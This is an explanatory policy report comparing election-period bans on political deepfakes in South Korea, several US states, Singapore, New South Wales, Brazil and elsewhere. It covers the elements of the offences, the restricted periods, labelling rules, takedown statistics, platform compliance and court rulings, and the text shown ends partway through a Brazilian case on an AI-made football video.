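# Enforcing election-period bans on synthetic political media: takedowns, fines, disqualification and labels compared

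## What the bans forbid, when they apply and how they are enforced

Election-period bans on synthetic political media prohibit publishing AI-generated or AI-altered depictions of politicians in the days or weeks before a vote. Texas has had one since September 2019. South Korea and Minnesota followed in 2023, Singapore in 2024 and the Australian state of New South Wales in March 2026. Brazil's electoral court has included one in its rules on campaign advertising. The bans differ in what they prohibit, how long they apply and the consequences for breaking them.

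Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI or similar software has generated or substantially altered. A political deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real politician saying or doing something they did not say or do, or that shows someone falsely expressing a political view. *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis 2026), a research paper for the New South Wales parliament, gives two examples in which no politician appears to speak: invented Taylor Swift fans supporting Donald Trump, and Bollywood actors who appeared to ask Indians to vote for the Congress party.

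Nobody knows how much of this material exists. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, run by university and private-sector researchers, held 114 political deepfakes when it opened in January 2024 and 2,201 by 20 April 2026. Both figures are probably too low, because Roth and Gotsis found only one Australian item in it, although the Australian press had reported several others.

### One clip, element by element

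A typical ban has five elements: a real person depicted, realism, falsity, intent or knowledge, and publication within the restricted period. Suppose that three weeks before polling day, a man who wants a mayoral candidate to lose posts a thirty-second video of her, made with an AI tool and without her permission. Her face and voice are convincing, and the video shows her announcing that she will close the town's hospital, though she never said this.

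A fake of a real candidate meets the first element of almost every ban, which concerns who is depicted. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, the person depicted can be any individual, candidate or not. South Korea's ban doesn't require a real person at all. Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act, published by the legislation ministry (법제처) as *공직선거법*, forbids anyone to make, edit, distribute, screen or post, for election campaigning, AI-made sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality. It therefore covers a photorealistic voter who does not exist as well as a cloned candidate.

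The laws vary most in how realistic a clip must be. Minnesota's test is whether a reasonable person would believe that the clip shows real speech or conduct. Singapore's threshold is lower. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann, the depiction need only be realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it. South Korea's National Election Commission has gone further, telling web portal operators that any possibility of misleading voters makes a video unlawful, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. The main offence in New South Wales has no explicit realism test. It covers electoral material that AI has substantially generated or significantly altered, except cartoons, animated drawings and anything that later regulations may exempt. The hospital clip would meet all of these standards,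 but a crude or absurd clip would not meet them all.

The test of falsity is whether the depicted event happened, not whether the message is true. Under Minnesota's wording, a deepfake of a candidate accurately reciting a promise from her own leaflet would still show her engaging in speech in which she "did not in fact engage". In November 2024, Australia's federal government proposed a test closer to the ordinary one for lying, in a bill against depictions of candidates that were inaccurate and misleading to a material extent. The bill lapsed in March 2025. South Korea's ban applies regardless of whether the content is true or the person shown consented, to which the civil-liberties group Open Net Korea objects in *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025).

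In some jurisdictions, consent can determine whether a deepfake is illegal. A candidate who clones her own voice to address voters in another language commits no offence in Minnesota, where lack of consent is part of the crime, or under the main offence in New South Wales, where written consent is a defence. In Brazil, the São Paulo electoral court's guide for campaigners, *Cartilha TRE SP sobre a propaganda eleitoral*, lists deepfakes that harm or favour a candidacy as forbidden even with the person's authorisation. In April 2025, South Korea's election commission warned voters that posting a deepfake voice or image is a campaign offence even when it supports a candidate, according to *6·3 제21대 대통령선거에서 지지하는 예비후보자의 딥보이스 음성 또는 딥페이크 이미지를 제작해*, an article in the legal newspaper 한국법률일보.

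The fourth element, intent or knowledge, distinguishes the person who made a clip from those who share it. Texas sets the most conditions. The Texas Legislature's *Election Code* requires that a person act with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, that the clip be a video "created with the intent to deceive", and that the same person both create it and cause its publication. Someone who only reposts another person's video does not commit this offence, and the offence does not cover audio recordings of a cloned voice. Minnesota's ban covers people who share a deepfake if they know it is one or recklessly disregard whether it is, and if they intend to injure a candidate or influence the election. Prosecutors in the Canadian province of Manitoba must likewise show that the distributor acted knowingly and meant to affect the result or undermine confidence in the election.

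In New South Wales, prosecutors need not prove that the publisher meant to deceive anyone. To avoid liability, the defendant must prove both that they took no part in deciding the content and that they had no reasonable way of knowing it broke the law. This comes close to strict liability, which does not depend on intent or knowledge, but it leaves a defence for innocent distributors. The man who made the hospital clip could not use that defence, though a friend who shared the clip in good faith perhaps could.

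### The restricted periods

Three weeks before the vote, the clip falls inside the ban period in South Korea and Texas. In places where an official act opens the period, whether the clip falls inside it depends on the election calendar.

| Place | Period begins | Period ends |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 90 days before election day | Election day |
| Minnesota | 90 days before a party's nominating convention; for primaries and general elections, the start of absentee voting | The convention; for primaries and general elections, no end date in the text |
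| Texas | 30 days before the election | The election |
| California (AB 2839, struck down) | 120 days before the election | The election, or in specified cases 60 days after it |
| New South Wales | Issue of the writ, the formal order that starts an election | 6 pm on election day |
| Singapore | Issue of the writ | Close of polling |
| Brazil (blackout added in 2026 to a standing ban) | 72 hours before the vote | 24 hours after the vote ends |

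Minnesota's legislature amended its ban in 2024, and in the 2025 text the 90-day period applies only before a party's nominating convention. For every other contest, the ban starts when people can first cast a ballot. The Minnesota entry therefore differs from most summaries, which usually give a flat 90 days before an election, as does the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024). The change makes sense because a fixed count back from election day doesn't account for people who vote early, but publishers have to look up the absentee-voting date for each contest.

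California's ban period comes from the legislature's digest of the bill, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. The period was the longest in the table and the only one besides Brazil's to continue after the vote, when disputes over the count take place. A federal judge suspended most of the law in October 2024 and permanently barred the state from enforcing it in August 2025; the state has appealed. Singapore's dates come from *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections*, the announcement of the bill by the digital ministry (MDDI).

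Brazil's entry describes only an addition to an existing ban. The 2024 resolution of the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) already forbids using synthetic audio or video in campaign advertising to harm or favour a candidacy, regardless of how far away polling day is. The TSE (2026) added a short blackout on publishing, reposting or paying to promote new synthetic content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is labelled and meets every other rule. The blackout's start is slightly unclear, because its wording can be read as counting the 72 hours back from the end of the vote, whereas the São Paulo guide counts them from the vote itself.

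US states that limit their bans to a set period before an election usually choose 90 days, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, a July 2026 survey by a firm that tracks state legislation. Colorado's period starts 60 days before primaries and 90 days before general elections. Any such period can miss videos posted just before it begins. In Texas, someone who makes a video, posts it 31 days before the vote and does not distribute it again appears not to commit the offence, even if voters are still watching the video on election day.

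### Outright bans and bans that a label lifts

Labelling the hospital clip as AI-made would change its legal position in most US states but hardly at all in South Korea, where a label has legal value only before the 90-day ban begins. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) describes a system that permits clearly marked material outside that period and prohibits it inside. In April 2026, before that year's local elections, the interior minister, Yoon Ho-jung, said AI campaigning was illegal whether or not it was labelled, as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026). His statement was broader than the law, which bans only material that is hard to distinguish from reality.

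New South Wales has two offences. The first covers material that falsely shows a real person doing something, and a label does not make it lawful. The second covers invented people, events and places that a reasonable person would take for real, such as a flooded street or a queue outside a closed clinic, but this material is lawful if it carries a statement that it is digitally generated. Japan has chosen to require labels rather than impose a ban. From 1 March 2027, anyone who distributes election material online containing AI-made or AI-altered images or video must label it, except for trivial edits and drawings that nobody would mistake for footage, according to the interior ministry's (総務省) outline of the amending law, *公職選挙法及び特定電気通信による情報の流通によって発生する権利侵害等への対処に関する法律の一部を改正する法律 概要*.

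The Minnesota and Texas laws contain no exception for labelled material, but a label might still help a defendant. A prominent statement that a video is fake makes it harder to prove that its maker intended to deceive, as Texas requires, or that a reasonable person would have believed it, as Minnesota requires.

Published counts of US state laws differ, partly because they were made at different dates and partly because they don't count the same things. The National Conference of State Legislatures, whose figures Roth and Gotsis use, counted 26 states in December 2025, two with prohibitions (Minnesota and Texas) and 24 with disclosure rules. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, counted 28 on 9 January 2026, including three with pre-election bans that made no exception for labelled material. The few weeks between the counts don't explain the gap, because Ballotpedia had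 already counted 28 in July 2025. Laws that expire may explain some of these differences. Ballotpedia's total comes with a note on a Massachusetts act of November 2024 that provided for its own repeal in February 2025.

MultiState's count, the most recent of these, stood at 31 states by July 2026. Four of them (Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas) forbid deceptive political deepfakes even when they are labeled. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein at the end of June, lists more than 30 states. It includes laws such as Virginia's and Montana's that give people a property-like right in their own face and voice, which is another reason totals vary. Thirty-one is therefore a fair figure for states that have enacted a law of some kind, but fewer have one they can enforce, because courts have blocked statutes in California and Hawaii. Minnesota's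 ban has survived so far. In February 2026 a federal appeals court let the state keep enforcing it during a lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

### How much political synthetic media deceives anyone

All of these laws rest on the idea that voters will mistake a fabrication for the real thing. The best available check on this is a 2025 paper by Walker and colleagues, which Roth and Gotsis summarise. Walker's team drew 70 political deepfakes about the 2024 US presidential election from the incidents database and sorted them by whether they could pass as real and whether they flattered or attacked their subjects.

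Items that were not meant to deceive and were positive made up 43.5%, for instance a candidate as a superhero. Another 34.8% were non-deceptive and negative, such as a politician drawn as the grim reaper. Potentially deceptive attacks came to 11.6% and potentially deceptive flattery to 10.1%. In total 78.3% worked by humour, emotion, cultural reference or framing, and 21.7% by deception. (The percentages fit 30, 24, 8 and 7 items out of 69, so one of the seventy probably went unclassified.)

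The sample is small, comes from a single election, and contains only incidents that the database's compilers thought socially or politically significant. The percentages also count items, not viewers, so they don't rule out that one convincing fake circulating the night before a vote could do more harm than fifty items showing superheroes.

On these proportions, a law that requires realism and an intent to deceive, as Texas's does, leaves about four fifths of such material alone, and so misses most of the ways people use synthetic media to influence voters. Dropping those requirements would mainly extend the law to jokes and fan art. The non-deceptive group also includes items that their makers had clearly marked as AI-generated, and South Korea's ban would catch the realistic ones because it disregards labels. Nearly half of the potentially deceptive items made their subject look good. Minnesota's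 law does not cover such items if the politician shown consented, and in New South Wales that consent is a defence to the main offence.

### Four tools and four standards

Once a clip meets the elements, authorities have four kinds of response.

- **Takedown:** a takedown request is an authority's notice asking a platform or user to delete a post, and a takedown order is a binding instruction to delete or block it, with a penalty for disobeying.
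- **Fines and prosecutions:** these punish the person who made or spread the clip, usually after the vote.
- **Disqualification:** an election offence costs the offender a candidacy, an elected office or the right to stand, as in Minnesota, where a court must declare that a convicted candidate for state or local office has forfeited it.
- **Labelling requirements:** people may publish synthetic media only with a statement that it is synthetic.

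The first standard for comparing the remedies is speed, because a remedy that arrives after polling day cannot help the voters who saw the clip. The second is fair procedure, meaning whether the poster learns of the complaint, hears the reasons and can object in time for the objection to matter. Acting quickly leaves less time for these steps, and the conflict grows as the restricted period gets shorter.

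The bans affect satire not only when officials delete jokes or prosecutors pursue them, but also when people withhold lawful speech because they fear enforcement. This chilling effect can't be counted because it leaves no record. How easily partisans can misuse an enforcement tool depends largely on who may invoke it. In South Korea, a candidate can ask a website directly to delete a post and, if the site refuses, go to the election commission. In Minnesota, a candidate whom a deepfake is likely to injure can seek an injunction against anyone reasonably believed to be about to publish one, so a campaign can take an opponent's supporter to court before the clip has appeared.

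## Takedown requests and orders by election authorities

South Korea's National Election Commission has asked websites and platforms to delete more than 21,000 deepfake posts since the country's ban took effect in January 2024. Singapore's Returning Officer, the official who runs its elections, gained the power to order such deletions later that year but did not use it in the May 2025 general election. The difference is partly due to what officials must establish. South Korea's commission only has to find that a post is realistic, AI-made campaign material, while Singapore's Returning Officer must also find that the candidate never said or did what the post shows, relying mainly on the candidate's own word.

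### How the Korean commission finds and classifies a post

On 13 May 2026, three weeks before South Korea's local elections, an AI-made picture of a man walking through a traditional market with shopping bags appeared on social media. His back was to the camera, but he wore a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket and resembled the party's leader, Cho Kuk, who was standing in a parliamentary by-election. The picture had thousands of views by the time Cho's campaign denied making it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Nobody in it says anything false or insulting, so it is a harder case than a fabricated speech.

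The commission also searches for such posts itself. For the presidential election of June 2025, it began full-scale monitoring on 9 April, with about 500 people in a new special response team and the cyber teams of its 17 regional commissions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election... National Election Commission Deploys Large-scale Surveillance Personnel*. For the 2026 local elections, a 440-member team was working from December 2025, six months before the vote. Members of the public also report posts. Naver, the country's largest search engine, opened a centre in 2024 where users can flag misleading AI-made election content, according to *Presidential Election, 3 June 2025*, a country summary by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy. The commission largely cannot see group chats on the messaging app KakaoTalk.

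Staff then have to establish that AI made the post. They use a program called Aegis, which the National Forensic Service and the Korea Electronics Technology Institute developed. An official told Korea JoongAng Daily that staff increasingly depend on it because they cannot tell many of the videos from real footage by eye. *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026) described a model, possibly Aegis itself, that the interior ministry and the forensic service had finished for the same elections. The model examines the overall flow of a video and looks for traces of manipulation in particular areas, such as the face. The ministry put the model's accuracy in validation at about 92%, but that figure alone doesn't show how often it flags a genuine video.

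Under the commission's broad reading of the law, the realism requirement is easy to meet. Whether a post serves election campaigning is harder to settle, because that depends on its purpose. South Korean courts look for active, planned conduct aimed at electing or defeating a particular candidate, and they infer that aim from the outward act, regardless of the poster's private intent. The commission allows deepfakes that only encourage people to vote, provided they neither support nor oppose a candidate or party. According to 한국법률일보, its April 2025 warning to voters also gave an example of an unlawful attack, in which someone makes a deepfake that plays up an issue about a candidate and posts it on a community site with a message that the candidate should lose.

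A caption urging people to vote for Cho would make the market picture unlawful. Without such a caption, the official would have to infer the picture's aim from the flattering scene and the date. The official does not have to decide whether the scene is false, whether Cho agreed to it or whether it harms him.

In South Korea's June 2022 local elections, some People Power Party candidates used an AI avatar of Yoon Suk Yeol, then president, to make it look as if he endorsed them, and the election commission had no penalty it could apply. A parliamentary committee took up the problem in November 2023 and at first leaned towards allowing AI-made material with a clear label. It moved to an outright ban after one member, Jang Dong-hyeok, argued that the law could hardly define which videos count as fake and that there was wide room for abuse. Under a ban on realistic AI material in campaigning,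 officials do not have to decide which videos are fake, but the ban also applies to supporters. The commission often receives complaints that it is interfering with posts people made only as fans.

### Requests, warnings and complaints

Once staff judge a post unlawful, the commission sends a takedown request to the site or platform that hosts it. The commission cannot delete the post itself, and Asia Business Daily reported criticism that it also lacks any power to punish on the spot. If the posting looks deliberate or malicious, the commission can also remind the person responsible to obey the law, issue a warning, refer the case for investigation or file a criminal complaint.

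The request totals below for 2024 and 2025 come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*, and the 2026 total comes from Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*.

| Election | Takedown requests for deepfakes | Action against people |
|---|---|---|
| General, April 2024 | 388 | 1 warning, 2 reminders to comply (by the eve of the vote) |
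| Presidential, June 2025 | 10,510 | Legal action against 3 people (reported in May 2025) |
| Local, June 2026 | 10,319 by 27 May | 32 warnings, 2 criminal complaints, 1 referral for investigation (by 20 May, with 8,832 requests) |

These totals count what the commission acted on, not how much deepfake campaigning took place or how much of it came down. By the eve of the 2024 vote, the commission had sent 384 requests, one warning and two reminders, according to Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online... Election Commission Requests Deletion of 73,000 Cases*. Those add up to 387, the number of deepfake posts that the newspaper later described as "detected" in that campaign. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament in October 2024 that the Korean commission had taken down 388 deepfakes (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*,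 2024), but 388 was the number of its requests.

Requests rose 27-fold between 2024 and 2025. Convincing clips became much easier to make in that time, but the commission also set up a new team to look for them, so the rise reflects both more deepfakes and more searching, in unknown proportions.

Six days before the vote, the interior ministry told a meeting that the 2026 total had reached 10,319. The commission had sent 1,487 requests in the previous week, or about 212 a day. Extrapolating from that pace, the total would have reached roughly 11,800 by polling day on 3 June, above the 2025 figure, as the ministry expected.

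By 20 May the commission had taken 35 measures against people for 8,832 takedown requests, or one for every 252. The ratio slightly overstates its leniency, because requests count posts and one person can write dozens. Even so, the commission rarely went beyond having a deepfake deleted to pursue its maker, and three of the 35 measures led to a criminal complaint or a referral. It was stricter with election offences in general. By 31 May it had recorded 1,482 violations of all kinds, of which 343, or 23%, led to a complaint or referral, according to Yang (2026), in *Election watchdog vows all-out enforcement push in final stretch of local elections*.

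Reports differ on which case was the first to go beyond a takedown request. Korea JoongAng Daily identified it as a complaint of 9 February 2026 against Park Seong-jin, who hoped to become a district mayor in Ulsan and had posted a fake news report in which *TIME* magazine picked him for the job. But OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025) records action against three people in May 2025, and MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes a local commission's fines on two people in December 2025 as the first enforcement. Police figures are higher than the commission's. *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가* (최, 2026) reports that police investigated 87 people for deepfake campaigning at the 2026 elections and sent 26 of them to prosecutors.

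### How fast platforms comply

A request helps voters only if the platform acts on it in time. The commission does not routinely break down its deepfake totals by outcome, but it gave Jung Heeyong, a People Power Party member of the National Assembly, data on unlawful election posts in general. Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports that the commission found 251,379 such posts across the two elections of 2022, the 2024 general election and the 2025 presidential election, and that 11,105 of them (4.4%) were still online when Jung released the data.

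Most of the posts in these figures were not deepfakes. About 70% broke the ban on publishing opinion poll results, and others spread false information or insulted candidates. Deepfakes accounted for 10,898 posts (the 388 and 10,510 in the table combined), or 4.3%. Jung's data do not include a separate compliance rate for them.

Foreign platforms were slower and left more posts up. Korean sites took an average of 3.5 days to delete a post, and foreign sites took 13.6. Facebook and Instagram together still had 8,338 of the posts, X had 1,374 and YouTube had 202. Combined, these were 89% of all the posts left online. The published non-deletion rates were 10.3% for X, 9.5% for Facebook and Instagram, and 7% for YouTube. These are somewhat lower than the rates the raw counts give (8,338 of the 79,671 posts found on Facebook and Instagram is 10.5%), so the commission may have calculated them on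 a different base.

If foreign platforms took as long to act on deepfakes as on other posts, an average of 13.6 days, a request sent on 20 May 2026 would have taken effect on about 3 June, the day of the vote. Many people vote before election day. In 2025, almost 35% of voters used South Korea's early voting, held four and five days before the presidential election. Most posts may have come down faster than the average, since a few that stayed up for months could account for much of it, and platforms may treat a fake video of a candidate as more urgent than an unlawful poll result. Jung's data can't settle either point.

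The commission works more closely with Korean companies. The internet industry's self-regulation body held the April 2025 meeting where the commission explained to portal operators how it interprets the ban. Naver, Kakao and several forums and chatbot makers attended, Asia Business Daily reported. For the 2026 elections, the Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting and internet regulator, planned a joint body with platform operators to speed up deletion and blocking until the vote was over. Jung wants legislation to make global platforms comply more strictly.

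### Contesting a Korean request

South Korean courts treat a takedown request as an official decision that they can annul. In a Supreme Court judgment of 11 December 2025, the operator of an online community for women won a challenge to one. The case arose under Article 82-4, the general provision on online campaigning, and did not involve deepfakes. But it depended partly on the question of campaign purpose, which officials also face under Article 82-8.

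On 13 April 2020, two days before a general election, Daejeon's city election commission asked the operator to delete three posts. The commission relied on a rule against insulting a sex or region in connection with a party or candidate for campaign purposes. One post urged readers to vote for right-wing parties and abused the left in crude sexual language. Another attacked a journalist or news outlet for singling out two women from the many candidates with criminal records. The third expressed rage at an unidentified man who had thrown a stone at a party member helping a candidate.

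The Daejeon High Court sided with the commission in April 2023, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling and held that none of the posts broke the rule. It accepted that the first post was campaigning but found that its sexual insults were not aimed at a party or candidate. It ruled that the other two did not seek to get anybody elected or defeated, so the commission had mistaken anger about a news story and an assault for campaigning. The High Court had made the same mistake after a full hearing, which suggests how hard this judgment is for staff working two days before a vote.

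The ruling came five years and eight months after the request, when the election the posts referred to was long over. The case then went back to the High Court.

### Singapore's takedown orders

Singapore's parliament passed the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, known as ELIONA, on 15 October 2024. Its ban applies to online election advertising, meaning online material that can reasonably be regarded as intended to help or hurt a party's or candidate's chances. The material must be realistic, be digitally generated or manipulated, and show a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, told parliament that labelling material as synthetic does not exempt it from the ban.

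Deciding whether a post misstates what a candidate said or did can require very fine judgment. Examples in the Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) include a recording of a candidate saying "I support tax increases" when the real words were "I do not support tax increases". In another, the editor has only inserted a long pause between two genuine sentences. A third moves a real speech about public housing from vacant land to a temple. Someone without access to the original recording might not detect any of these changes.

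Under the act, a candidate who wants a post removed sends the Returning Officer an online request, with a declaration that the post misrepresents them. Teo said the candidate is best placed to know whether it does, especially when the alleged remark was made in private. Officials test whether the content has been manipulated. *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* names one of their tools, AlchemiX, which compares the voice in a suspect video with a recording of the speaker's real voice. To judge how realistic the content is, officials consider how closely the likeness, expressions and mannerisms match the person's, whether lighting or sound is inconsistent, and whether a familiar setting makes the scene more believable.

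If the conditions are met, the Returning Officer can issue a corrective direction, the act's name for a takedown order. It can require the person who posted the content, a social media service or an internet access provider to remove the content, block it for users in Singapore, or stop or reduce the account's activity. Teo said the government expected a response within hours. A social media company that fails to obey without reasonable excuse commits an offence and faces a fine of up to S$1 million. Anyone else faces a fine of up to S$1,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both.

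A candidate might try to use the system to suppress a genuine but embarrassing recording. Knowingly making a false declaration is therefore an illegal practice under election law, punishable by a fine of up to S$2,000 and a bar on standing for election. A candidate who has already won can also lose the seat, which is likely to be a far stronger deterrent than the fine.

The act is weaker against flattering fakes. Rival candidates and members of the public can report one, but officials will still ask the person shown for a declaration, and that person gains from keeping quiet. The bill punishes false declarations but not silence. Teo replied that the government can act without a declaration in exceptional cases, when the facts are widely known or it has reliable data on what the candidate really did. Officials would then have to decide without help from the person who knows the truth.

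People who think a direction was wrong can send evidence to the Returning Officer. If the officer rejects their appeal, they can ask a court for judicial review, which examines whether the decision was lawful. Content that does not meet the conditions can go back up. Teo set no deadline for either step, although the 2025 campaign lasted only nine days.

### Singapore's 2025 election

The ban first applied from 15 April to 3 May 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Goh (2025), in *Countering misinformation requires both laws and access to trusted news sources*, reported that the authorities invoked neither ELIONA nor POFMA, the older law on online falsehoods, which usually requires a correction notice beside a false statement. The 2025 releases listed by Elections Department Singapore (2025) are consistent with this. The only one about a takedown, dated 25 April, concerns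 foreign online election advertising, which a separate ban covers.

In *Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025* (Teo, 2025), Teo explained that there had been little to remove. She said there had been no surge of malicious synthetic content and that people had mostly used AI for memes, parodies and light-hearted voiceovers. She did not say how many requests candidates had made, so officials may have received some and turned them down.

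Some hostile synthetic media appeared, but the act does not cover the kind that was used. After nomination day on 23 April, more than 20 fake Facebook and Instagram accounts spread misleading posts about parties and candidates, and many of the accounts used AI-generated images to pass as Singaporeans, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister* (2025). The local news site Mothership (2025) reported that the authorities were investigating. An AI-generated face for an invented citizen does not show a candidate saying or doing anything, so the Returning Officer could not have ordered its removal under the deepfake ban.

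Members of parliament had asked during the debate why the bill did not cover deepfakes of influencers or entertainers endorsing a candidate. Teo replied that nobody could say how influential a person would have to be for the ban to apply, or who would decide. The narrow scope makes the official's task more definite, but it leaves out invented people, whom South Korea's ban covers. That the law went unused for one election season is weak evidence for or against it, because the threat of losing a seat or paying S$1 million may have deterred people, there may have been few candidate deepfakes to deter, or both.

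### What officials decide and what they publish

Singapore would handle the market picture of Cho Kuk differently. Officials would have to decide whether viewers would recognise a man seen from behind as the candidate, and they would ask Cho to declare that he had not taken the walk it shows. If he declined, the picture would probably stay up, because the government would need other evidence of where he had been. A Korean official can decide the case from the post alone, which makes it possible to send hundreds of takedown requests a day.

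If an editor cut the word "not" from the tax recording by hand, Singapore's ban would still apply, because it covers the older techniques MDDI lists, such as dubbing and splicing. South Korea's ban targets AI-made material, so officials there would have to rely on other offences, such as spreading false information.

Officials can make different errors under each method. In South Korea they don't have to decide whether the candidate said something, but they may mistake commentary for campaigning. In Singapore they rarely have to guess what happened, but they may trust a candidate who is lying or misjudge what some members of the public would believe. The two countries also appoint these officials differently. According to International IDEA, all three branches of government appoint South Korea's nine commissioners, whereas Singapore's Prime Minister appoints the Returning Officer.

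South Korea publishes running totals of its requests and measures, which show the scale of enforcement but not whether a particular request was justified. A lawmaker made the breakdown by platform public. In Singapore, Teo said the public would be told of directions issued against offending content so that voters could take them into account, but the Elections Department had not yet worked out how to do this. A notice for each order would let outsiders check individual decisions, though it might also draw attention to the fake. Singapore has kept its detection methods partly secret, on the ground that people would otherwise learn to evade them.

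During the state elections of spring 2026, India's election commission required platforms to act on misleading or unlawful AI-made content within three hours of being notified, according to News On AIR's *Election Commission urges responsible use of social media during ongoing elections* (2026). The Election Commission of India (2026) reported identifying and acting on more than 11,000 posts and links between 15 March and mid-April. That figure combines removals with police reports, clarifications and rebuttals, so it does not show how many posts were removed.

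India's election commission disclosed earlier figures only in response to a freedom-of-information request. In May 2024, it told the applicant that it had issued 21 takedown orders to Facebook since January 2023, according to a ruling on the legal database Indian Kanoon. The applicant had also asked whether the people who wrote the posts received notice or a hearing before removal, and whether any authority could hear an appeal.

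## Takedowns by court order and by platforms' own duty

Brazil's highest electoral court, the TSE, and the regional courts below it organise elections, write the campaign rules and settle disputes about them, so a party that wants a deepfake removed files a lawsuit. Platforms must also remove unlawful synthetic media without waiting for an order. Both routes applied in the 2026 general elections, held on 4 October with a presidential runoff on 25 October.

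The rules are in a 2019 resolution on campaign advertising that the TSE has amended for later elections. Resolution 23.732 of 2024 added the labelling requirement for synthetic media, the standing ban on deepfakes, and a list of cases in which platforms share liability with the person who posted. *Resolução Nº 23.755* (2026), which the justices adopted unanimously on 2 March, widened the platforms' duties, made some cases easier to prove and added the 72-hour blackout.

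### From petition to appeal

Article 96 of Brazil's 1997 Elections Law lets any party, coalition or candidate file a petition against unlawful campaign advertising. Electoral prosecutors can also file one, but ordinary voters cannot. Petitions about the presidential race go to the TSE, those about state offices and Congress to the state's regional electoral court, and those about mayors and councillors to a local electoral judge.

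The petitioner can ask for an urgent order at the same time. A single judge decides that request, often before the other side has replied, and grants it, with a deadline, if the petitioner will probably win and delay would do harm. Brasil de Fato's *TSE ordena que Flávio e Nikolas removam vídeo de crianças contra Lula* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze ordered Flávio Bolsonaro, the Liberal Party's presidential candidate, and Nikolas Ferreira, a federal deputy, to remove a video within 24 hours. The video showed children and was directed against President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was seeking re-election.

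An urgent order from one TSE justice takes effect immediately, and the full seven-member court reviews it afterwards. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE manda retirar do ar publicações de Lula, Janja e deputados* (2026) describes this sequence in orders requiring Lula, his wife and several deputies to take down posts criticising Bolsonaro.

The ordinary case then continues under the Elections Law, which gives the defendant 48 hours to answer, the court 24 hours to rule, the losing side 24 hours to appeal, the winning side 24 hours to reply and the appeal court 48 hours to decide. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the case lasts a week, and a post under an urgent order stays offline throughout. The urgent order is therefore a prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops speech before a court has made a final ruling that it is unlawful.

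The procedure is fast partly because it leaves little room for evidence. In the TSE's *Representação Nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), a case against Meta's Brazilian company, Bellizze described it as a summary procedure that allows no expert examination and requires the petitioner to submit complete proof at the outset. This works when the dispute is about whether a video carries a label, which a judge can check by playing it, but works badly when the question is whether a poor-quality recording is genuine.

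Resolution 23.755 lets a judge reverse the burden of proof when it would be excessively hard for the petitioner to show that a file was manipulated. The defendant must then show how and at which stages of production AI was used, and that the information is true.

Researchers from three Brazilian organisations that work on free expression and the internet (ARTIGO 19, Aláfia Lab and IRIS) object that campaigns could use this rule against authentic material. A person who filmed a real event on a phone may be unable to prove that no AI was used, and someone who reposted a clip may not know how it was made. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, add that detection software still makes too many errors to settle the question alone.

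The timetable strengthens the objection, because a defendant has 48 hours and no expert stage in which to prove a negative. Two safeguards partly offset this: the judge must give reasons for reversing the burden, and the resolution lets electoral courts bring in forensic specialists from universities, a change that Boselli and colleagues welcome. But unlike Singapore's law, the rule does not penalise candidates who falsely disown a real recording.

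### The football video

The TSE set out its reasoning on realistic synthetic images in August 2026, in a case about an AI-made football match. On 13 June, Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy allied with Lula, had posted an Instagram video in which "Lula's team" beat its political opponents. The players closely resembled Lula, Farias and Flávio Bolsonaro. The caption linked Bolsonaro's side to criminal militias and used a pun that merged the Portuguese words for family and militia. According to the petition, the video had 30,600 views, and Farias had about 727,000 followers.

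The Liberal Party asked the court to order the video removed, forbid Farias to repost it, warn other platforms and require automatic blocking by hash, a digital fingerprint that lets a platform recognise copies of a file. Justice André Mendonça granted some of these requests. The full court unanimously upheld his order on 14 August in the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação Nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026).

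Mendonça started from the principle that electoral courts should interfere as little as possible in political debate. He accepted that satire, sporting metaphors and harsh or unpleasant criticism do not justify an order by themselves. He also distinguished criticism from factual accusation. Saying that a candidate tolerates organised crime can be an opinion, but saying that he took money from a criminal group needs some basis in fact.

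The video lost its protection because of its form, which combined realistic likenesses of real people, no clear notice that AI had made them, and a hostile electoral message. Mendonça did not think the images were crude enough for everyone to recognise them as invented. He also did not think the playful tone settled the question, because people watch short clips on social media without context and with little attention.

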